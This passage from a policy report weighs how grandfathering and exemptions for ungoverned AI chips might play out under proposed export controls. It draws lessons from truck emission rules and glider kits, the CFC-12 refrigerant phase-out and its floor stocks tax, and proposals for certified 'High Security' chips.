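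Huizenga's draft covers only data-centre chips, so a powerful workstation card might do much of the same work without a governance feature. Gunmakers exploited a similarly narrow definition in the 1994 ban, and the government was still extending its restrictions on imported rifles in 1998.

Chipmakers would find it harder than gunmakers to greatly increase supply before a deadline. Makers of assault weapons more than doubled their output within a year, whereas Nvidia was already short of chips before the 2023 deadline. Even if total supply did not rise, buyers abroad could still get a larger share by outbidding others.

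The temporary benefit that Roth and Koper found probably would not carry over to chips either. It came from speculators who locked their guns away, where criminals could not easily get them. Storing a gun costs little, but chip owners would lose rental income by storing their chips, so they would keep most exempt chips running and might rent them to customers who want to avoid governed ones.

Resale rules may limit the premium more than any of these factors. A private owner could sell an exempt assault weapon without federal paperwork, and a registered machine gun keeps its status however many times it is sold. Under Huizenga's draft, an exempt chip abroad would lose its exemption on resale, so a lawful buyer would have no reason to pay extra for it unless Commerce chose a lighter mechanism for old chips than for new ones. The premium would remain mainly in unlawful sales, where the buyer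 also risks getting caught.

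## Truck engines before and after emission rules

The collectors who set the prices of many grandfathered guns can mostly ignore running costs, but haulage companies cannot. A large truck can cost well over $100,000, and its owner weighs fuel, repairs and lost working days much as a data centre operator weighs electricity and failed chips. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has limited the exhaust from new truck engines since the 1970s, but owners of older trucks could mostly keep using them. Truck buyers rushed to buy before the strictest of these rules took effect in 2007, and for about a decade afterwards some bought new trucks with old engines.

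### Keeping old vehicles longer

A rule on new vehicles can keep old ones in use longer. The economist Howard Gruenspecht described the mechanism in a 1982 study of car emission standards. The rule makes new cars more expensive, so some buyers choose used ones, which raises the value of used cars. Owners usually scrap a car when a repair would cost more than the repaired car would be worth. If an old car needs a $1,500 repair and would then be worth $1,400, its owner scraps it. If the rule raises that value to $1,600, the owner repairs the car and keeps driving it. Old cars pollute more, so this Gruenspecht effect cancels part of the rule's benefit.

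Jacobsen and van Benthem (2015), in *Vehicle Scrappage and Gasoline Policy*, estimated the size of the effect from American records of used-car registrations and prices. When petrol prices rise, less efficient used cars lose value compared with more efficient ones, so the researchers could measure how scrapping responds to a change in value. They found that a 10% rise in a car's value cuts scrapping by about 7%. Using this result in a model of fuel-economy standards, they calculated that people keeping older cars would cancel out 13–16% of the expected fuel savings.

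The loss depends on how much worse the rule makes the new product for a typical buyer. In the worked example, the premium on ungoverned chips is 1% where ordinary buyers set the price. At that premium, data centres would scrap only 0.7% fewer chips if they responded as car owners do. A feature that slowed every chip, or that ordinary buyers seriously distrusted, would keep many more old chips running.

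### The rush before the 2007 standards

The 2007 standards cut the soot a new truck engine could emit by 90% and the nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, by more than 90%. The nitrogen-oxide limit took full effect in 2010. EPA expected the rule to add $3,230 to the price of a heavy truck and $4,600 to its lifetime running costs. Manufacturers and industry analysts predicted surcharges of $7,000 to $10,000.

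Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, modelled how haulage companies should respond to such a warning. In the model, a company buys a truck if the profit it expects over the truck's life covers the price, and retires the truck when running it costs as much as it earns. After a rule raises the price, companies put off buying until freight rates have risen enough to pay for the dearer trucks. For every extra dollar on the price, a truck's yearly earnings must rise by

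r / (1 − e^(−rT))

dollars, where r is the interest rate and T is the truck's life in years. At 8% interest and a ten-year life, that is about 14.5 cents, so a $10,000 surcharge raises yearly earnings by about $1,450.

A truck bought just before the rule avoids the surcharge but still earns the higher freight rates that follow, so companies buy early. The extra trucks push freight rates down at first, and companies stop buying early when the losses from these low rates cancel the later gains. Low rates also drive the oldest and dirtiest trucks off the road, which offsets some of the pollution from the trucks bought early. The rush doesn't change how many trucks the market needs in the long run, so the model predicts an equally large slump after the rule starts.

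The researchers tested this on monthly American sales of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest kind, from 1991 to 2015. Sales averaged 14,367 a month. They predicted each month's sales from the size of the economy, the oil price, the year and the time of year, then compared predicted and actual sales around July 2007, which they took as the start of the standards. In the seven months before, sales were about 4,000 to 4,450 a month higher than predicted. In the seven months after, they were 4,700 to 5,200 a month lower. Buyers therefore brought forward roughly 28,000 to 31,000 purchases, about two months' normal sales, and sales then fell short of predictions by 33,000 to 37,000 trucks. The two totals are statistically indistinguishable, as the model predicts.

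Their method produces some of this symmetry by itself because it compares each month with the average for its calendar year. If sales fall during a year for any reason, the early months look unusually high and the late months unusually low. Actual sales in the first half of 2007 were about 14,550 a month, close to the 25-year average. The main bulge came earlier. According to the trade magazine FleetOwner, Class 8 sales were 284,008 in 2006 and fell 47% to 150,965 in 2007.

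Freeman, Robo and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Engine Regulations on Heavy-Duty Vehicle Manufacturing Employment, Production, and Sales*, doubt that the rule caused the swing. Three environmental groups commissioned their study, partly to answer the claim that emission rules cost jobs in truck factories. Freeman and colleagues compared heavy trucks with cars and light trucks, and found that Class 8 sales were 45% higher than expected in 2006 and 23% lower in 2007. But the fall came mostly in the second half of 2007, when a slump caused by the rule should already have been easing. Truck sales have tended to drop before recessions, and a recession began at the end of 2007. The researchers also point out that earlier studies of the rule disagree widely. The largest estimate came from the consultancy NERA, whose figures the dealers' association NADA cites.

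| Study | Extra sales before the rule | Lost sales after it |
|---|---|---|
| NERA, cited by NADA | 104,077 (2005–2006) | 149,272 (2007–2008) |
| Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins | 28,000–31,000 (December 2006–June 2007) | 33,000–37,000 (August 2007–February 2008) |
| EPA, 2021 | None | About 15,400 (January–June 2007) |
| Freeman and colleagues | 45% above expected (2006) | 23% below expected (2007) |

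A 2007 report in Heavy Duty Trucking may explain the delay. Engine makers had built extra engines in 2006, and truck makers could lawfully install them in trucks built in 2007. One dealer in Portland, Oregon, had stocked up on 450 trucks with 2006 engines and still had 52 left. Buyers could therefore get the old engines well into 2007, which would have delayed the full slump. Some pre-buying almost certainly took place, since dealers openly stocked up and Class 8 sales far outpaced car sales. But the approaching recession makes it impossible to say how much of the slump the rule caused.

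The surcharge that early buyers avoided was also smaller than they had feared. Many dealers told Heavy Duty Trucking that the new engines were adding about half of the $10,000 that manufacturers had announced, perhaps because sales were slow. Speculators in assault rifles had similarly overestimated future prices in 1994, but haulage companies could at least use the trucks they had bought.

Not every emission rule sets off a strong rush to buy trucks early. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins saw no swing around the rules of 1998, 2002 and 2010 as strong as the one around the 2007 rule, although Lam and Bausell (2007) found that truck production rose by 20–23% in the six months before the 2002 rule took effect that October. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins suggest that the 2007 rule was different because it was the most expensive and because its technology was unfamiliar, so companies feared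 breakdowns as well as the price. They expected little pre-buying before fuel-economy rules, because the buyer gets the extra cost back in lower fuel bills. A governance feature on a chip is more like a soot filter, since its benefits go mainly to people other than the buyer.

Buyers rushed to order trucks again in 2026, ahead of a tougher nitrogen-oxide limit for 2027 engines. Fisher's *Class 8 prebuy window slams shut as 2026 build slots sell out* (2026) reports that by September manufacturers had no production capacity left for the year. Factory capacity limited how much buyers could stockpile, as it had with Nvidia's A800s in 2023. In July, EPA proposed keeping the limit but relaxing other requirements that manufacturers blamed for higher costs, according to Lockridge's *EPA Proposal Could Ease 2027 Truck Costs and Buying Uncertainty* (2026). Orders surged again in November while the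 rule was still unclear, but De Lombaerde's *Class 8 truck orders soar after October swoon* (2026) credits strong freight rates and pent-up demand.

Manufacturers may also be able to keep selling engines that miss the new limit by paying a penalty, an option that FleetOwner's *EPA 2027 updates* (2026) discusses. Such a penalty would limit the premium on older engines, because nobody would pay more to avoid the rule than the penalty costs.

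### New trucks with old engines

A glider kit is a new truck without an engine, transmission or rear axle. An assembler adds the missing parts, usually from an older truck, and sells the result as a glider. The practice began as a way to reuse a good engine after a crash wrecked the rest of the truck. The old engine had to meet only the emission standards of the year it was built.

*Glider Kit, Engine, and Vehicle Regulations*, a Congressional Research Service briefing that draws on EPA documents, puts glider sales at a few hundred a year in 2004–2006. Sales grew more than tenfold after the 2007 standards, and EPA assumed sales of 10,000 a year from 2015, about 6% of Class 8 sales in an average year. The true figure is uncertain, and a 2016 report in Heavy Duty Trucking put 2015 sales at more than 20,000. EPA concluded that the growth "reflects an attempt to avoid these more stringent standards".

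Most gliders reportedly had engines designed to meet the 1998–2001 standards, which allowed twenty times as much nitrogen oxide and ten times as much soot as the 2010 standards. In 2017 EPA's laboratory tested gliders against ordinary trucks from 2014 and 2015. At motorway speeds, the gliders emitted about 43 times as much nitrogen oxide and 55 times as much soot. In stop-start driving, they emitted four to five times as much nitrogen oxide and 50 to 450 times as much soot.

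The tests covered only a few trucks, and members of Congress questioned their independence because EPA scientists had been in contact with the glider makers' competitors. The EPA Office of Inspector General investigated, and its report, *EPA's 2017 Glider Vehicle Testing Complied with Standard Practices* (2019), cleared the testing methods. Glider makers had relied on a Tennessee Tech University study, which found that rebuilt engines performed about as well as new ones. The university later said that its data did not support this finding, according to Trailer/Body Builders.

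EPA estimated that without new limits, gliders would make up 5% of the heavy tractors on the road in 2025 and produce about a third of that fleet's nitrogen oxides and soot. At those shares, the average glider would emit nearly ten times as much of these pollutants as the average other heavy tractor. A small share of buyers using an exemption can therefore undo a large part of a rule's benefit.

### The limit of 2016

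In October 2016 EPA required the engine in a glider to meet the standards for the year the glider was assembled. It exempted engines that were less than three years old, had run under 100,000 miles or were still within their official useful life, so that owners could reuse a good engine from a wrecked truck. An engine's age runs from its original date of manufacture, even if it has been rebuilt, according to the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

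The rule gave assemblers some time to adjust. In 2017 each could build as many gliders with older engines as it had built in its best year from 2010 to 2014. From 2018 small companies could build that number or 300, whichever was lower. *EPA gives glider manufacturers a free pass* (2018), a blog post by the energy-efficiency group ACEEE, reports that Fitzgerald Glider Kits, the largest assembler, built 3,000 in 2017, so the cap would have cut its output by 90%.

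In November 2017, under a new administration, EPA proposed repealing the limits. It now argued that a truck with a used engine was not a "new motor vehicle", so the agency had no power to regulate it. The White House budget office sent the final repeal back because EPA had not analysed its effect on pollution. On 6 July 2018 EPA promised not to enforce the cap for the time being. A federal court suspended that promise twelve days later, and EPA withdrew it on 26 July.

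The cap stayed in place, but the glider trade ended. From 2021 all gliders also had to meet greenhouse-gas standards for the whole vehicle. Transport Topics' *The Glider Truck Is Gone, but Not Forgotten* reports that Fitzgerald and its competitors gradually left the business because these rules made it unworkable. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that the agency abolished all federal greenhouse-gas standards for motor vehicles in February 2026. That removes one obstacle to a revival, but EPA had set the limits on nitrogen oxides and soot under separate powers.

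The big truck manufacturers Volvo, Daimler and Navistar backed the limits on gliders, although Daimler's own brands sold glider kits. All three had spent heavily on cleaner engines, and gliders competed with their new trucks, whose prices had to cover that spending. A chipmaker that had paid to develop a governance feature would have a similar reason to want rules against ungoverned alternatives.

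### Why companies bought gliders

Assemblers said that a glider cost about 25% less than a new truck, used less fuel and spent less time in the workshop, which made it popular with small businesses and drivers who owned their trucks. Overdrive's *Gliders losing altitude* adds that buyers could get a better-equipped truck for the money. Assemblers also pointed out that reusing engines saved steel. Some argued that gliders' total effect on pollution was tiny and that many, such as concrete mixers, covered few miles, but the EPA thought most were long-distance trucks.

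The evidence for the fuel claim is good. EPA's own tests found that gliders emitted 10–20% less carbon dioxide, and so burned less diesel, although the tests did not account for air resistance. Emission controls use energy, and cutting nitrogen oxides often requires burning more fuel. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that supported the limits, estimated the advantage at 7–9%, or 4% against more recent trucks.

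Even a modest fuel saving matters to a haulage company. Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins cite a survey in which fuel made up 38% of operating costs and truck payments made up 10%. At those shares, burning 10% less fuel would save 3.8% of operating costs, while paying 25% less for the truck would save about 2.5%. If the truck burned only 4% less fuel, the lower price would save more.

There is less evidence for the claim about repairs, which comes mainly from people who sold gliders. But it fits the suggestion that companies stocked up before 2007 partly because they distrusted the new technology. Engines built to the 2010 limit also need a special fluid to clean their exhaust, and their control systems must cut power if the fluid runs out. The expiring licence proposed for AI chips would work in much the same way, and either system would slow the machine of an honest operator who forgot to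 refill the tank or renew the licence.

Gliders also avoided other rules. Some escaped a 12% federal tax on new heavy trucks, which may explain part of their lower price. Many did not need the latest safety equipment, such as electronic stability control. In July 2017 the regulator for haulage companies confirmed that trucks with engines from before 2000 did not need an electronic logging device, which records drivers' hours so that inspectors can catch drivers who exceed the limit. Of the equipment gliders could lack, this device is the closest to a location check on an AI chip, because it monitors the user. The guidance came too late to explain the growth in sales before 2015, but it gave drivers who wanted to exceed the limit a reason to choose an old engine.

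Most glider buyers probably had no objection to clean air and would have accepted a clean engine that was as cheap and reliable as the old one. EPA's account still holds, because the standards caused the extra cost they were avoiding. But buyers' motives affect what would bring them back. Making emission systems cheaper and more reliable would have won over most glider buyers, and doing the same for location checks would reassure ordinary chip buyers. It would make no difference to smugglers, who do not want their chips located.

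### Old chips in new servers

Gliders differed from grandfathered machine guns mainly in supply. Nobody could add to the stock of lawful machine guns, but assemblers could keep making gliders as long as they could find old engines to rebuild, and the country had a great many. The price of a glider therefore depended on what it cost to build, and buyers kept most of the benefit of avoiding the rule. Gliders sold for 25% less than governed trucks. Because they were so easy to supply, regulators would have been wrong to take this low price as a sign that few buyers wanted to escape the rule.

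A similar loophole could appear if an exemption for old AI chips covered the processor itself. A workshop could take exempt processors from worn-out servers, fit them to new boards with better cooling, and sell them as new machines without a governance feature. The number of old processors would limit this trade, but processors that would otherwise be scrapped would stay in use. Huizenga's draft partly closes this loophole abroad, where a resale would end a chip's exemption, but it might not cover a workshop that rebuilt servers for their existing owner.

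Old chips are also less attractive than old engines were. A 1999 diesel engine could pull the same load as a new one on less fuel, whereas an old chip uses more electricity than a new one for the same work. Ordinary data centres would therefore have little reason to rebuild chips more than a few years old unless new ones were scarce.

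## Refrigerants: stockpiles, smuggling and a tax on old stock

CFC-12, sold under the trade name Freon, was the main coolant in American car air conditioners until the early 1990s. It destroys the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet light. The United States stopped making it for domestic use at the end of 1995, but owners could keep and sell existing stock so that mechanics could refill the systems already on the road. Congress had exempted old guns in much the same way, but it also taxed the old CFC-12.

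### The deadline and the price

The Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty, set a timetable for cutting production of ozone-destroying chemicals. In 1990 its members agreed that industrial countries would stop making CFCs by 2000. EPA later moved the American deadline forward to 31 December 1995, partly in response to petitions from environmental and industry groups, according to its *Accelerated Phaseout of Class I Ozone-Depleting Substances*. Developing countries had until 2010.

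The law restricted new supply but not use. The U.S. Code (2021) defines "consumption" of these chemicals as production plus imports minus exports, so refilling a car's air conditioner from an old cylinder did not count as consumption. Recycled CFC-12 was also lawful.

Around 1990 CFCs cost about $1 a pound before tax, judging by the $2,250 a tonne given in the National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992). By 1994 the price was roughly $9, based on a report in Chemical and Engineering News, *Producers of CFC alternatives gear up for 1996 phaseout*, that a $4.35 tax made up nearly half of it. In 1996, after production had ended, CFCs retailed for $28 to $40 a pound, according to an industry guide cited in Boroshok's Internal Revenue Service (IRS) article *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*. The three figures come from different points in the supply chain, so the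 size of the rise is approximate, but even the lowest 1996 price was about three times the 1994 price.

### How much people stored

Tax records give an unusually direct measure of hoarding. Each January, dealers and other businesses that held CFCs for sale or for use in manufacturing paid a small tax per pound on their stock. Dividing the tax paid on CFC-12 by the rate gives the number of pounds they held. The receipts come from two articles by Boroshok, the second of which is *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993*. The production figures come from UNEP's *US Production of Group I CFCs*, which weights each chemical by the damage it does to ozone.

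| Year | US production of CFCs (weighted tonnes) | Tax on CFC-12 held, per pound | CFC-12 held on 1 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 127,712 | $1.68 | About 20 million lb |
| 1994 | 78,208 | $1.00 | About 42 million lb |
| 1995 | 34,728 | $1.00 | About 51 million lb |

Dealers' stocks therefore grew about two and a half times in two years while production fell by nearly three-quarters. Total stocks were larger, because the tax exempted manufacturers' and importers' own inventories and anyone holding less than 400 pounds. Boroshok cites an estimate that 90 to 150 million pounds of CFCs were stockpiled around the time of the deadline.

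Chemical, car and packaging companies stored about 90% of that stock and had promised it to large customers under long-term contracts. Small companies competed for the other 10%, which may help explain why retail prices rose so high even though there was no general shortage.

Demand was also slow to fall. By the deadline, owners had replaced about 26% of the large building coolers that ran on CFCs, but had converted the air conditioners in only 5,000 of roughly 90 million cars. A car needs only a few pounds of refrigerant, so at $40 a pound a three-pound refill would cost $120. Many drivers would pay that to avoid converting the system.

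The stockpile of CFC-12 lasted. *How much CFC-12 is actually left?* (Mahoney, 1999) summarises a report for EPA that put yearly demand at 27 million pounds, 83% of it for vehicle air conditioning. At that rate, a stockpile of 90 to 150 million pounds would last three to six years. In May 2000, a sales manager at a refrigerant supplier still expected there to be enough for everyone who needed it, because demand was falling along with supply (Powell, 2000, *Are there enough refrigerant supplies to go around?*).

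### Smuggling in the 1990s

The tax led to CFC smuggling before the ban took effect. By 1994 the tax was more than twice what it cost to make CFCs, according to ACHR News' *Glancing Back CFCs Go to Washington*. Smugglers who avoided it could undercut dealers who paid it and still make money. An EPA official warned buyers to be suspicious of any refrigerant priced below the $4.35 tax. A customs agent in Miami said that only drug smuggling was bigger there.

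After the ban, the price gap between countries grew. The Associated Press' *Government cracks down on CFC smuggling*, from January 1997, reports that CFCs sold for less than $2 a pound in India and Mexico, where production was still legal, and for $13 to $20 on the American black market. The black-market price was at least six and a half times the foreign price, a wider gap than between American and Chinese prices for most smuggled AI servers.

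Official estimates of the quantity disagree:

| Period | Pounds smuggled into the United States | Source |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-1995 | 20 million | Trade journal cited by Boroshok |
| 1994–1995 | 15–30 million | Report for EPA, summarised by Mahoney |
| 1996 | 20 million | Officials quoted by the Associated Press |
| 1996–1997 | 7.5–15 million | Report for EPA, summarised by Mahoney |

The last two rows cannot both be right, since the total for two years is smaller than the figure for one of them. Officials gave the figure of 20 million pounds in 1997, but it had already appeared in a trade journal in July 1995, so they may have been repeating an old number. According to the report for EPA, law enforcement halved the trade. Even after that, smugglers would have been supplying roughly 14% to 28% of yearly demand. Customs had seized a total of 1.5 million pounds by January 1997.

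Carol Browner, then head of EPA, said the black market was delaying the switch to newer refrigerants. The companies that made those refrigerants stood to gain from a crackdown, as truck makers did from one on gliders. Their trade alliance complained that smuggled CFCs penalised firms that obeyed the law.

### The tax on old stock

Congress began taxing ozone-destroying chemicals in 1990. The tax per pound is a base amount multiplied by a factor for how much the chemical damages ozone (1 for CFC-12). The base rose from $1.37 in 1990 to $3.35 in 1993 and $5.35 in 1995, and *26 USC 4681* adds 45 cents for every year since, for a base of $19.30 in 2026. Manufacturers and importers pay the tax when they sell or use the chemical.

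Boroshok gives two views of this tax's effect. It may have cut use further than the treaty required by raising prices. Or it may mainly have moved money to the Treasury that producers would otherwise have kept, since limits on production would have raised prices anyway. The second view fits 1994 better. Of a $9 price, $4.35 was tax and at most about $2.20 was the cost of production. The remaining $2.50 or so covered distribution and extra profit, which suggests that scarcity was already pushing up the price.

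A tax that rises every January gives dealers a reason to stock up in December. To remove that incentive, Congress added a floor stocks tax on inventory held on 1 January, equal to the difference between the new year's tax and the old one. On 1 January 1994 the tax on CFC-12 rose from $3.35 to $4.35 a pound, so anyone holding taxable stock owed $1 a pound.

The charge can be much larger if the main rate jumps. Congress kept halon-1301, a gas used in fire extinguishers, almost exempt from the tax until the end of 1993. The IRS's *Exports of Chemicals That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995), a set of tax regulations, gives the example of a dealer who held 25 pounds of it on 1 January 1994 and owed $1,081.22, about $43 a pound.

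### What a dealer gained

Suppose a dealer bought 1,000 pounds of CFC-12 in 1994 at $9 a pound and sold it in 1996 at $28, the bottom of the retail range, for a gain of $19,000 before costs. The dealer would have owed floor stocks tax of $1,000 on 1 January 1995 and $450 on 1 January 1996, the latter at the rate of 45 cents a pound in the IRS's *Form 6627 Environmental Taxes* (1996). The total tax of $1,450 was less than 8% of the gain. At a sale price of $40 a pound, it would have been less than 5%.

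Earlier buyers paid more tax but also gained more. If the pre-tax price was still about $1 a pound in 1992, CFC-12 would have cost around $2.70 a pound, including that year's tax of $1.67. A dealer who held 1,000 pounds of it until 1996 would have paid floor stocks tax four times, for a total of $4,130, about 16% of a $25,300 gain.

The four payments add up to $4.13 a pound, the difference between the $1.67 tax included in the dealer's purchase price and the 1996 rate of $5.80. The floor stocks tax brings the total tax on old stock up to the rate on new stock, so that nobody profits from a tax increase by buying early. But most of the dealers' gain came from scarcity, and the tax took none of that gain. Excluding tax, the price of CFC-12 rose from about $1 a pound to at least $22.

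Hoarding was therefore profitable despite the tax. Refrigerant in a sealed cylinder does not age, so the hoarding condition from the worked example applies without the loss of computing value. At 8% interest, the dealer who paid $9 in 1994 needed about $12 in 1996 to break even after both tax payments, and even the lowest black-market price was higher than that. The floor stocks tax would have had to total $9.50 a pound, instead of $1.45, to take half of that dealer's gain.

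### R-22 and its yearly steps

R-22, the usual refrigerant in home air conditioners for decades, does about a twentieth as much damage to ozone as CFC-12 and was never subject to the tax. EPA phased it out by limiting how much companies could make and import each year. In 2009 EPA set the limits for 2010 to 2014, as a step towards ending production of all such chemicals by 2030. It gave companies allowances based partly on their past volumes.

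A known schedule should discourage a last-minute rush. If everyone can see that a durable product will become scarcer, some will buy it early, which raises today's price and lowers the later one until the price rises only fast enough to cover interest and storage. CFC-12's price rose much faster than that, by something like 76% a year between 1994 and 1996, perhaps because production limits and long-term contracts left little for speculators to buy.

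The schedule for R-22 was less predictable than it looked. The limits were to be 100 million pounds in 2011 and 90 million in 2012, but in January 2012 EPA proposed cutting the 2012 figure to between 55 and 80 million, according to ACHR News' *EPA Proposes Faster R-22 Phaseout* (2012). ACHR News' *Wholesalers in Early Days of New Allocations* (2012) reports that wholesalers did not know what would happen to prices or supplies. R-22 had been abundant until that year, when prices rose, according to ACHR News' *The Way You Recover R-22*. The rise makes sense because owners of stock that will soon be scarcer have a reason to wait for a better offer.

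EPA could respond to hoarding because it reset the limits on new R-22 every few years. It based them partly on a model of how much R-22 existing equipment would need, and in its 2013 rule it adjusted that estimate for surplus stock from earlier years. By letting in less new R-22 to account for this stock, EPA kept the total supply near the target. This also supported the price of the hoarded R-22, which had less new supply to compete with.

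High prices also drew out other supply. ACHR News' *R-22 Users Hit Hard in the Wallet* cites a Florida contractor who said he relied more on a supplier of recycled refrigerant during another price rise. Demand also grew because some manufacturers used a loophole to ship new air-conditioning units without refrigerant. Installers could then fill these units with R-22 on site, much as old engines were put into gliders.

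There is no good price series for R-22 to compare with the CFC-12 figures. HomeGuide's consumer guide *What is a fair price for R-22 refrigerant?* gives a wholesale price of $50 to $80 a pound. That suggests old stock eventually became expensive despite the gradual steps, though they spread the price rise over many more years.

Basing allowances on past volumes also creates an incentive to raise those volumes early. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2005), a peer-reviewed study, examines how countries could gain by raising production before the treaty talks, because a higher starting figure would leave them a larger allowance after the cuts. If Commerce ever exempted AI chips in proportion to a company's past purchases, buyers would have the same reason to order more in advance.

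### What carries over to AI chips

The largest difference between CFC-12 and AI chips is ageing. A dealer could keep CFC-12 for two years and sell it unchanged, so storing it was much safer than storing AI chips, which lose computing value every year.

Installed equipment also matters less for chips. Tens of millions of ordinary drivers needed CFC-12 for their cars' air conditioning, and their demand kept its price high. Hardly any ordinary buyer needs an ungoverned chip. The nearest case is a data centre that must replace a failed processor in an old server with another of the same model, and that demand would be small. A high price for old chips would therefore be stronger evidence of demand from evaders than the high price of CFC-12 was.

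AI chips are also easier to trace than refrigerants. Smuggled CFC-12 was the same chemical as legal old stock, so once a cylinder was inside the country, an inspector had little except its price and paperwork to tell whether it was legal. Each AI chip can be identified individually, so a register could show whether it was exempt.

Ungoverned chips might also be smuggled, but out of the United States instead of into it. Smuggled CFCs came from countries where production was still legal, such as Mexico and India. Huizenga's draft of the Chip Security Act does not cover chips inside the United States, so if makers sold ungoverned versions there, the American market could become the source. Makers could prevent this by putting the same feature in every chip they sell.

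A floor stocks tax would be harder to apply. About 980 businesses paid the American one in 1995, so collecting from large holders is practical, and most AI chips also belong to large companies. But the holders who matter most to export control are abroad, where the IRS cannot tax their inventory. There is also no rising tax on new chips to match, so the rate would have to reflect the expected premium on ungoverned chips, which nobody knows before the rule starts.

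The R-22 episode also suggests that if buyers expected strict rules, ungoverned chips could become more expensive as soon as Commerce published its proposal, months before any chip had to carry the feature.

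## Policies that make governed chips the better purchase

The tax on old refrigerant stock made the ungoverned good slightly less profitable to hold. A government or chipmaker can also make the governed good more attractive, and the worked example shows roughly how much more attractive it has to be.

Suppose buyers can get any number of ungoverned chips, but each costs $2,000 more than a governed chip after counting its lower speed or the smuggler's fee. Suppose also that the trade associations are right and ordinary buyers would pay $3,000 to avoid the feature. All 10,000 ordinary buyers then choose ungoverned chips, and each is $1,000 better off. Evaders lose between $0 and $20,000 from the feature, so the 90% who lose more than $2,000 also choose ungoverned chips.

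A policy worth a little over $1,000 per governed chip would bring back every ordinary buyer. Keeping half of the evaders would take $8,000 per chip, and keeping all of them would take $18,000.

### Easier licences for certified chips

The most direct way to encourage buyers to choose governed chips is to loosen export controls on them. The Commerce Department raised the idea in October 2023, when it tightened its rules on AI chips and asked for technical solutions that might let it exempt some of them. In response, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, 2024), a working paper from the research institute RAND, described two features that could justify an exemption. The first is offline licensing, the expiring permission explained at the start of this report. The second is the fixed set, which lets a chip exchange data at full speed only with a particular group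 of other chips, so a buyer cannot join many servers into a cluster for training a large model.

A fixed set does not disadvantage a buyer who runs models on a few chips, but it would hurt an honest company that trains large models as much as it would hurt an evader. Some ordinary buyers would therefore have a strong reason to avoid it, as they would with a general performance cap.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, by Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, sets out a more detailed plan. The plan would amend Low Processing Performance (LPP), a licence exception for small orders that the Commerce Department created in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. Under LPP, a company in a country facing partial restrictions could import chips with the computing power of 1,700 H100s each year without a licence. Burga valued that allowance at $42.5 million, or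 $25,000 a chip.

In countries where smuggling seemed most likely, including Malaysia, Singapore and India, Burga would cut the allowance to 200 chips. Chips with a new "High Security" certificate would keep the allowance of 1,700. A maker would apply once per model, and the approval would cover every identical chip. To qualify, the maker would have to show that the chip has at least one of these features:

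- a way for the exporter and the Commerce Department to verify regularly, for example every month, that nobody has moved it to a barred destination;
- a limit that makes it much less useful for prohibited purposes, such as training powerful models, especially in a barred destination.

The governance feature would also have to resist or reveal tampering and be costly to remove, preferably at a cost that rises with the number of chips. Chips with location checks could qualify 60 days after the rule was published, and chips with performance limits could qualify after ten months. Chipmakers would have to report successful tampering, and the Commerce Department could revoke a certificate.

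Burga prefers this to a universal requirement because many features still need years of research, and a premature mandate could make chips slower or too expensive. Location checks are the exception because they can use functions that advanced chips already have. The chipmaker would pay for testing, which would help an understaffed licensing agency.

Under this plan, a company in Malaysia that wanted 1,000 chips could import certified ones at once but would need a licence for 800 uncertified ones. An H100 rented at the October 2026 rate of $2.82 an hour earns up to about $2,000 a month before power and hosting, so avoiding a month's delay would be enough to bring back the ordinary buyers in the example. An evader who loses $12,000 from the feature would have to avoid about five months of delay.

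The lower allowance for uncertified chips does more against evaders than the certificate does. Burga notes that smugglers can set up shell companies within days for as little as a few thousand dollars. Importing 17,000 H100s a year would take ten shell companies under the old allowance and 85 under the new one. At an assumed $5,000 each, 85 companies would cost $425,000, about 0.1% of the value of the chips. A smuggler could easily afford that, but would have to pass off 85 new companies as genuine customers, and each one would add to the risk of getting caught.

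### Evidence that buyers respond to privileges

Burga's main precedent is the Commerce Department's 2016 decision to exempt sensitive data from normal export restrictions if its owner encrypted it to a strict standard. All the major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard and advertise this to customers. Companies will evidently adopt a security feature to avoid licensing. But customers had a reason to want encryption even without the exemption, because it protects their own secrets, and it sent no information about them to a government.

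Commerce also applied a version of the idea to chips in its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule made one type of approval for foreign data centres depend on the operator's ability to verify that chips had stayed in the country, and it named timed location checks as a possible method. Commerce never enforced the rule, so it produced no evidence on what buyers would choose.

In June 2026 six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the Chip Security Act. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reports that they predicted verification would bring more sales, faster approvals, larger deals and access to new markets. The reasoning is that a licensing officer who can check where chips end up has less reason to refuse an order. The bill's sponsors made the same case in March, telling the commerce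 secretary that new ways of preventing smuggling would "open new markets" (Senator Cotton's office, 2026).

The six companies have a commercial interest in the bill, because chip exporters would need services like theirs. One of them, GeoComply, already checks customers' locations for Amazon Prime Video and the betting company FanDuel. The companies' forecast also depends on the Commerce Department, since the bill requires verification but does not guarantee quicker licences.

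A reseller's view is more useful here because resellers make money from the chips, not the tracking. In Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with a base in Malaysia, complains that honest customers who have already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. He says the company would still adopt Nvidia's tracking software if promising to do so would help customers get approval. This is one executive's opinion, but it matches what the theory predicts for an ordinary buyer whose main problem is getting a licence.

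### Whether privileges loosen the controls

The main objection to these privileges is that more chips would leave the country, and the exporting government could not get them back if someone found a way to disable the feature. This objection applies fully to RAND's approach because it exempts some chips that would otherwise need a licence.

Burga replies that conditional controls need not loosen existing limits, even if the certificate turns out to be worthless. The plan would keep the existing allowance of 1,700 chips for certified chips and lower it for uncertified ones. Burga would also offer no privileges in China or Russia, where the state could devote large resources to breaking the feature.

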